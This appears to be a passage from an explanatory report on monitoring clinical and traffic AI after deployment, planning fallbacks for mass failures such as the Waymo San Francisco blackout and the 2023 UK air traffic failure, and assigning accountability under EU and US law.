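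Watching many measures produces false alarms. Checking ten measures monthly at the 5% level would give about six false alarms a year. Setting the limits at three standard errors would reduce that to about one every three years, but small changes would take longer to detect. A cumulative sum test, like the one for surgeons' results, is better at detecting small changes that last.

### While the outcomes are still unknown

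Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients a month and predicts that 100 of them will develop a disease, but drift raises the true number to 130. One month's patients are enough to show the difference. But if the disease takes a year to appear, the hospital won't learn of the problem until 13 months after it began, when 13,000 patients will have received predictions that were too low.

Many outcomes are slow to appear in the data. A breast-screening programme may wait two years to learn which cancers it missed, and a change in the crash rate at a junction with two crashes a year takes several years to detect. Even sepsis, which develops in hours, may enter the data only when someone codes the patient's record after discharge.

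In the meantime, an organisation can use partial results. The screening programme learns fairly soon how many of the women it recalled had cancer. A hospital can have a doctor review a random sample of cases each week without seeing the model's answers. It can also count how often staff reject the model's advice. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and acceptance among the evidence a hospital can collect from ordinary use. In the health technology publication Pulse+IT, Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Australia's Healthdirect service, describes feedback from clinicians' overrides as one of the most valuable safeguards in a service that used AI to sort patients.

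A rise in overrides is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate is weak evidence that the AI is still working well. In the heart-sound experiment, most participants failed to notice that the AI had deteriorated.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) compared alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients in the later period, but 43% more alerts per day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

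The number of alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%, so alerts per patient rose to 2.2 times their earlier level (1.43/0.65). The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses were receiving so many.

Covid causes fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. Hospitals had also postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have identified people who needed urgent attention, and the comparison doesn't show how many were wrong. Still, a simple count of alerts per patient could have revealed the change within days, long before anyone had reliable figures on who had sepsis.

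### How many hospitals keep checking

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many hospitals monitor their models after launch. In a 2023 survey that Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* (2025), 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The survey counted any such check, including one before launch, so continuous monitoring was probably rarer.

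*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) gives a more alarming figure, from a review of 12 clinical deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. The figure is hard to check because Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors. Yesil also concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent", which the evidence doesn't establish, since a hospital may monitor software without describing it in a paper. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about 22% of all deployments having such oversight.

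Hospitals that want to monitor clinical AI have little advice to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use. An English hospital trust built its own checklist after using AI to detect fractures. According to *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, monitoring was among the gaps that recurred in the trust's projects.

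### When every machine asks for help at once

Monitoring gives an organisation time to deal with gradual decline. A sudden failure calls for a fallback, a way to continue the work when the automated part fails. The fallback is often a group of people who help with cases the machines can't handle.

Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute, and the machines normally send 5 a minute. That looks generous. If requests arrive independently, more than 20 would come in the same minute only about once in 23 years. But a power cut affects every machine at once, so the requests are no longer independent. If demand jumps to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute:

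| Minutes after the jump | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 30 minutes |

If demand then returned to normal, the staff would need another 40 minutes to clear the queue. The queue could grow faster than in the table, because a stopped car can block others that then need help too. If every 100 waiting cars led to one more request a minute, about 820 requests would be waiting after an hour.

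Calling in ten more staff after half an hour would stop the queue from growing but leave 300 requests in it. Halving the number of incoming requests at that point would clear the queue within an hour, without any extra staff.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

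Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and it says they had worked in smaller outages.

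*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the city's account and cites figures that Waymo had disclosed by then. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of nearly two stops per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it. Some news reports and official summaries mistakenly give the number of stops as the number of cars, describing more than 1,500 stalled cars.

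For every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, then, there was one long stop, though some of the stops may have had other causes. Emergency crews met several of the stalled cars:

- One blocked the way to the substation fire itself, and firefighters had to spend time moving it.
- Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown, although another crew had already arrived.

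During San Francisco's power outages, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special hotline 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

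Waymo told the regulator it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city has records of at least four incidents. The city thinks its figure is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

Waymo's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the company may also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures showed some Waymo cars blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Waymo could settle much of this by publishing when and where each car stopped. At a hearing in January 2026, it declined to say even how many had stalled, citing trade secrets,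 according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

### What changed afterwards

Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had updated its cars to handle dark traffic signals better and improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars, but wouldn't say how many staff it had added for emergencies. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now alert the whole fleet to an outage, so that cars don't need to ask remote staff. This is the most promising change for keeping the queue short, because it reduces the number of requests.

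However, it does nothing about requests with another cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again stopped in traffic lanes, this time among the crowds and heavy traffic around the city's fireworks. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the mayor's complaint that the cars were "blocking key streets and ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill". The mayor asked the state for rules requiring companies to prove in advance that they can cope with such events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games.

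### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for the whole UK. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed an independent panel to investigate, which published its final report in November 2024.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace. Software at NATS, the company that manages most air traffic over the UK, takes each plan and extracts the British part of the route for controllers. To find where this flight would leave British airspace, it searched for the next point on the route, Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. Devils Lake in North Dakota, much earlier on the route, has the same code. The software matched Devils Lake instead, so it produced a route that left the UK before entering it.

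The software then shut itself down, as it was designed to do when it might otherwise give controllers false information. The backup system took over, received the same plan, applied the same rules and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. A backup that applies the same rules protects against a broken computer, but not against an input that the software can't handle. The software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this problem.

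NATS had about four hours of flight data stored, so the failure didn't have to delay anyone. But an engineer couldn't restart the system remotely, and the more senior engineer on call took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS didn't ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The system was working again after about six hours.

Until then, staff entered plans by hand, at no more than about 60 an hour, whereas the automated system could process several hundred. If airlines had submitted 300 an hour, the backlog would have grown by 240 every hour, so NATS had to restrict flights to keep them safe. The panel found that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Over 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 others had shorter delays. Many were stranded for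 days because planes and crews were in the wrong places.

Shutting down protected people in the air but severely affected people on the ground. If the software could reliably isolate the one faulty plan, setting it aside for a person to examine and processing the rest would have been just as safe.

### A fallback plan

An organisation should run only as many machines as its staff can support. Suppose each of the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout had sent a help request every ten minutes, and each request took a minute to answer. Waymo would have needed about 83 people answering continuously, more than the 70 remote operators it reported for the whole country. The company could hire more people, run fewer cars or reduce how often the cars send requests.

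A hospital faces the same limit when it uses software to save staff time. If a breast-screening programme had cut its staff in line with the Swedish trial and the software failed, the remaining staff would have to do 79% more readings. The programme could safely postpone mammograms for a few days, but an emergency department that relies on software to decide whom doctors see first can't make its patients wait that long.

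Each machine also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. Traffic lights can return to a fixed schedule. If someone tells nurses that sepsis alerts have stopped, they can go back to a short checklist each time they measure a patient's pulse and blood pressure. A car that can't get help should pull over early, while there is still space at the kerb, rather than wait in a traffic lane. Emergency crews need a phone line with its own staff. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo attributed its slow hotline to the same surge in requests that delayed its cars. From 1 July 2026, a state law required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

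Drills can show whether these arrangements work before anyone depends on them. San Francisco asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them, and test them in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road. A useful drill would reproduce the load of a real emergency, for example by having dispatchers make 31 hotline calls while hundreds of simulated cars send requests for help. An air traffic control drill could feed faulty flight plans to test copies of the main and backup systems, and check how long the right engineer takes to arrive on a public holiday.

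Finally, somebody must have the authority to switch the system off, and should know in advance when to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that before hospitals start using high-risk software, they prepare a plan for withdrawing it. Withdrawal can be partial. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose withholding, downgrading or suspending automated actions when the conditions that made them safe no longer hold. For instance, if a data feed is faulty, a hospital could restrict software that normally orders blood tests to suggesting them until engineers have repaired the feed.

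Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at 5:55 pm, nearly five hours after the blackout began. It might have acted much sooner with an agreed trigger, such as an average wait of five minutes for remote help. Regulators can also step in. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had already suspended freeway service that May because of trouble in construction zones.

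A long suspension of the service could lead to more injuries if Waymo is right that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. Stalled cars can also keep blocking streets after a service is suspended. The city received the most reports of blocked streets between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because many of its stalled cars had not been moved. The person with the authority to stop the service therefore also needs enough drivers and tow trucks to remove the cars.

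## Deciding who is accountable for harm

When a patient dies after a missed warning, the family may want an explanation, someone to blame, money, and proof that the hospital has fixed the fault. People call all of these accountability, but different people can owe each one.

Suppose a contractor's software mistimes a set of traffic lights and a cyclist gets hurt. The city's signal engineer may be best able to explain what happened. The contractor may have to pay even if its programmers were careful. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, because no reasonable test would have exposed the fault, but someone still has to correct the timing before the next rush hour.

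An organisation that only looks for someone to blame can fail to learn why the harm happened or to prevent it from happening again. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide the details that would explain the harm, and dismissing one of them does not change the software.

### Why blame is hard to place

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way of knowing, and blaming the whole group, because that gives no individual a reason to act differently. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance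 that was not their own fault.

Software that learns from data also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the usual view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A developer who trains a neural network doesn't write its rules, and both the developer and the doctor who uses it may be unable to predict its output for a new patient. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

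People often blame the nearest human operator for harm, even when the operator had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. At Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

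One reply to Matthias is that organisations choose to use these machines. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argued that a responsibility gap will appear only if people arrange responsibility in a way that leaves one. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict what it will do but is still answerable for keeping it. Similarly, a hospital that installs a sepsis model knows the model will miss some patients, even if nobody knows which ones.

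This reply works well for paying compensation and fixing faults, since neither requires anyone to have foreseen the particular harm. It works less well for blame. A hospital may test a model carefully and choose a sensible threshold, and a patient whose illness the model missed may still die. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, as when a properly prescribed drug has a rare side effect. That seems fair, rather than a gap in accountability that someone needs to fill.

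*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for keeping people responsible. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk failed this condition, because doctors wanted to help the sickest patients and the model would have sent some of them home. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

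Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An engineer who understands an adaptive traffic light and sets its limits could meet both, even though no one approves each change of the light. A doctor who signs every prescription without knowing how often the software is wrong would not meet the second.

### A missed sepsis alert

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a sepsis model. To reduce alert fatigue, the model sends no further alerts about a patient for eight hours after a nurse dismisses one, unless the hospital changes that setting. At 1 am an alert sounds for a woman recovering from surgery. Her nurse, who has nine patients, examines her, finds only a slightly fast pulse and dismisses the alert. By 3 am her risk score has doubled, but the model sends no second alert. A doctor finds her gravely ill at 7 am and starts antibiotics. She dies two days later.

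| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In its tests, 6% of patients with a dismissed alert developed sepsis during the silent period | The default setting and the instructions | Let a sharp rise in the score end the silence |
| Hospital | Nurses had complained twice about the silent period | The setting, staffing and training | Shortened the silence or required a second check |
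| Nurse | The patient looked fairly well, and nine in ten alerts were false | Whether to dismiss the alert and when to return | Checked the patient again at 3 am |

The nurse is likely to be blamed, having been closest to the patient and dismissed the alert. But the decision was reasonable at 1 am, and nobody had explained that the software would hide a rising score after the alert was dismissed. Blame would be fairer if the nurse had dismissed the alert without looking at the patient, or had skipped a required check despite having time for it.

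The developer and the hospital had better information than any one nurse. If nurses dismiss 1,000 alerts a year, a rate of 6% means that 60 patients develop sepsis while the software is giving no alerts. A nurse who dismisses 20 of those alerts would expect about one such patient a year and could easily put it down to bad luck. The danger is visible only across many cases, so only the organisations with the combined records could have seen it.

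How the hospital and the developer should share the blame depends on what the developer disclosed. If the developer gave the 6% figure prominently and advised a shorter silence, the hospital has the weaker excuse. If the developer left the figure out, the hospital still had two complaints to investigate, but the developer withheld the fact that would have shown how serious they were.

The other duties are easier to assign. The hospital can work out what happened that night and tell the family, and it can change the setting the same morning. The developer can explain to the family why no second alert sounded. Only the developer can warn every other customer and change the default, so a settlement with this family would leave the fault in place elsewhere.

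### Europe's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them, called deployers. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

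None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. The invented sepsis model would probably fall in the second group.

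If a developer puts a model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will cover it only after its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the unchanged version that hospitals buy later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could use an old design indefinitely without these duties, although medical device law would still apply. The exemption gives developers a reason to put off redesigning their models, which is unfortunate because drift makes unchanged models less accurate.

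Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a more basic criticism of laws like this. It reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the laws require. Worse, requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and shift responsibility from the agency that chose it to the employee who operates it. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

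Fieldwork in hospitals gives this criticism some support. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) describes two cases from a study of four hospitals. In one, doctors and software reached diagnoses together, and a cardiologist spoke of negotiating with "my digital colleague". In the other, staff knew they were responsible for overseeing the AI, but they trusted it naively and understood little about how it worked, so they contributed little of their own judgment. Such fieldwork can't show how common either case is, but the second is consistent with the heart-sound experiment, in which few doctors and students noticed that the AI was failing.

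van Voorst also argues that regulators are wrong to picture a separate human who steps in when a machine errs, because agency is spread across people and technology. Even so, a hospital can accept that nobody made a diagnosis alone and still name the person who must investigate a wrong one.

The European rules partly answer Green's objection, since they require a deployer to give overseers authority and support, not just put a person in front of a screen. They don't require the deployer to show by experiment that its overseers catch mistakes, though a hospital could test this voluntarily by planting a few errors.

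### How far the AI Act reaches traffic

Road traffic software counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component, a term the European Union narrowed in 2026. Software used only to improve performance or efficiency doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The definition would probably cover a program that reopens a closed motorway lane, because a mistake could cause a crash. It would probably not cover a program that suggests signal timings to cut delay, for an engineer to approve. An adaptive traffic light is harder to classify because the harm from a software failure depends on what other equipment is installed. The failure could kill someone, but it may cause only queues if separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights and enforces the minimum crossing time for pedestrians.

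Air traffic control is mostly outside the AI Act. Aviation has its own EU regulation, and the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. An air traffic authority therefore needs to watch for those rules rather than rely on the 2027 and 2028 dates. Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, also does not cover traffic systems.

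### Who pays under Europe's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose the invented developer releases its sepsis model in Europe after that date. The directive would help the patient's family in several ways:

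- Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the tests behind the 6% figure. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely.
- The developer can't reduce what it owes the family by pointing out that the nurse also made a mistake, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital.
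- It can't escape liability for a missing safety update that it was able to supply.

The third rule is a direct remedy for the crumple zone, at least where money is concerned.

The family would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, but no alarm catches every case, so one missed patient would be weak evidence by itself. The eight-hour silence is stronger evidence because the developer knew of the danger and could have removed it cheaply.

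A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Choosing a threshold that the developer offers is unlikely to count as substantial modification, but retraining the model without the developer's consent might, so a hospital should get that consent in writing. National law still governs claims that a hospital or nurse was negligent, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

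The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that three of the 27 member states had finished and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If a country is late, a patient there normally can't sue a private developer under the directive alone.

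Traffic software is a product too, so someone hurt in a crash could claim compensation under the same rules. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would not compensate commuters for an hour in a jam or airline passengers for a cancelled flight.

### American law

In the United States, the FDA regulates some clinical software as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted software that supports a doctor's decision without replacing it. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

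The exemption thus substitutes a doctor's review for the regulator's, which is what Green warns about. The FDA has tried to limit this. Its 2022 guidance classed software that warns of urgent conditions, such as sepsis, as a device, partly because hurried doctors are more prone to automation bias. The January 2026 revision was more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

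Malpractice law in the United States is mostly state law. A patient usually has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, for its own failures, such as ignoring the nurses' complaints. A patient can also sue the developer, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

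Causation can defeat a claim even when everyone agrees that there was a mistake. Suppose that among 100 patients like the woman in the example, 20 would die if they received antibiotics at 3 am and 25 if they received them at 7 am. The delay causes five deaths, but nobody can tell which five. For each family, the chance that the delay caused the death is

5 / 25 = 20%

Courts usually require more than 50%, so all 25 families would lose.

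Some states compensate patients for the lost chance of survival. Here that chance fell from 80% to 75%, so a family might receive $50,000 for a death valued at $1 million. If all 25 families sued, they would receive $1.25 million for five deaths worth $5 million. Nobody can prove which patients were harmed, although the harm to the group is certain, as with heart attacks caused by a common drug. Lawsuits therefore give hospitals and developers too little reason to fix small, widespread faults, so regulators or the hospitals themselves have to find another way to get them fixed.

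European claimants would face a similar calculation, but the law would help them more. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage, and the developer has to rebut that presumption. No court has yet decided whether showing a 20% chance would be enough to rebut it.

### Whom would a jury blame?

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

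| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist, since chance could explain the small differences from the first row. An AI that was right made the radiologist look considerably worse. But when the researchers added that half of this AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

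Participants read a short account online, without the experts and deliberation of a real trial, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about actual verdicts. The pattern still matters for hospitals because a doctor who fears being sued has a reason to follow every alarm, including those that are probably wrong, and patients would then have more unnecessary tests. In the sepsis example, a jury that knew only that the nurse had dismissed a correct alert might judge the nurse harshly, so the hospital's record that nine in ten alerts were false would be important evidence for the defense.

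### Medicare's approval pilot

In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's existing rules. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The pilot excludes emergency and inpatient-only services.

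The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, but approvals can be automatic. This rule makes sense for patients, because a wrong refusal can deprive someone of treatment. It does less to prevent the software from approving an operation that a patient would be better off without.

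Critics doubt that the clinicians really make the decisions. The digital rights group EFF, which has sued for records of the programme, argues that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and that little is known about the systems in use. Before the launch, the American College of Physicians warned of unintended consequences in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). Members of Congress have since demanded more data, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

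The dispute is also about how the companies are paid, which is a percentage of the savings associated with their reviews. Pons, a Medicare official, told KFF Health News that the companies can't have pay arrangements "tied to denial rates" and that safeguards would remove any incentive to refuse proper care. Pay can be based on savings without being tied to denial rates, but a company that approves every request still earns nothing.

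The safeguards are substantial. CMS audits the companies' decisions, cuts their payments for inaccurate ones and can expel a company that makes too many. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. A company also loses its payment for a refusal if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal over the claim.

Appeals alone would be a weak check. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 patients' requests, and ten of the patients appeal and win. The company loses its payment for those ten refusals but keeps it for the other 90, unless an audit finds that they were wrong too. The audits therefore need to include a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

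Medicare could settle much of the argument over who decides by publishing how long clinicians spend on each refusal and how often they reject the software's recommendation. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software is good or that clinicians agree with it out of habit. Medicare could find out which by having other clinicians judge some of the same requests without seeing the recommendation.

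### The government's admission over the Reagan airport collision

On 17 December 2025 the US government admitted liability for the collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan airport. Government lawyers wrote in a court filing that the United States had owed the plaintiffs a duty of care, "which it breached" (CBS News, *U.S. government admits fault in midair collision that killed 67 people*, 2025). The filing responded to one of about two dozen lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* (2025).

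PBS's *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) reports that the admission covered the controller, who had broken procedures on when to rely on pilots to keep aircraft apart, and the helicopter pilots, who had failed to keep a proper lookout. But the government rejected claims of systemic failure or inherently dangerous airspace, according to AVweb's *Government Acknowledges Role in DCA Collision*.

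Six weeks later, the NTSB put the FAA's failures concerning the helicopter route ahead of the errors by the crew and the tower. It also found that the Army had failed to make pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

The law may explain part of this difference. People can sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but generally not for decisions that involve policy judgment, which could include where to put a helicopter route. By admitting the individual errors, the government accepted a duty to pay without conceding anything about the route. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and doesn't decide liability, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

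The admission means the families no longer have to prove that the government was negligent, but it doesn't settle how much they will receive or whether anyone else must contribute. In Australian Aviation's *US government admits responsibility for deadly Washington crash*, a lawyer for one family says the government rightly acknowledged that it was not solely responsible. The lawsuit also blames a failure to analyse available data, a claim much closer to the NTSB's findings than to the government's admission.

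The controller is unlikely to owe anything personally, because federal law makes the government pay for negligence by employees doing their jobs. But the public filing focuses on the controller and the helicopter crew, who died in the collision and can't give their side, and it denies that the system was at fault. This comes close to what Elish describes.

### Records and named duties

An organisation can answer most questions about an accident only if it has kept the right records beforehand. In the invented sepsis case, these records would matter most.

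| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Software version, and every risk score with its time | Whether the model detected the decline at 3 am |
| What the nurse's screen displayed | Whether the nurse could have known about the silence |
| The nurse's response and reason | Whether the nurse examined the patient |
| Each setting, who approved it and on what evidence | Why the silence lasted eight hours |
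| Staff complaints and the replies | Whether the hospital knew of the danger |

The record needs to include the risk scores even when no alert sounds. A log that contains only alerts would have no entries after 1 am, and the family would never learn that the software had calculated that the risk had doubled.

Six months is too short to keep such logs. Under the new European Union rules, an injured person has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A developer or hospital must disclose only the evidence it still has, so routine deletion after six months could leave a patient with no way to prove what happened. Hospitals should keep the logs of any serious incident until the deadline for a claim has passed, and routine logs for at least three years where privacy law allows it.

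Records also have to include decisions that seem minor at the time. The Reagan tower combined control positions on the night of the collision, and the NTSB now wants supervisors to note in the daily log when and why they do this. A supervisor who has to write down a reason may reconsider, and investigators would know whether the positions were combined because of a staff shortage or out of habit.

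Each duty then needs a named person responsible for it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. A regulator would look for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, what should trigger intervention, and whom to contact next. In the sepsis case, the hospital could make one doctor responsible for the alert settings and give that doctor a deadline for answering nurses' complaints. It could also have the developer name an engineer who must report dangerous defaults to every customer.

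A traffic authority can also name a person responsible for signal limits and for flight routes or road layouts that staff report as dangerous. The named person must have the power and time to make changes. If the doctor responsible for alert settings needs permission from a committee that meets twice a year to shorten the period when alerts are silenced, the hospital has chosen whom to blame without giving that doctor the power to fix the settings promptly.
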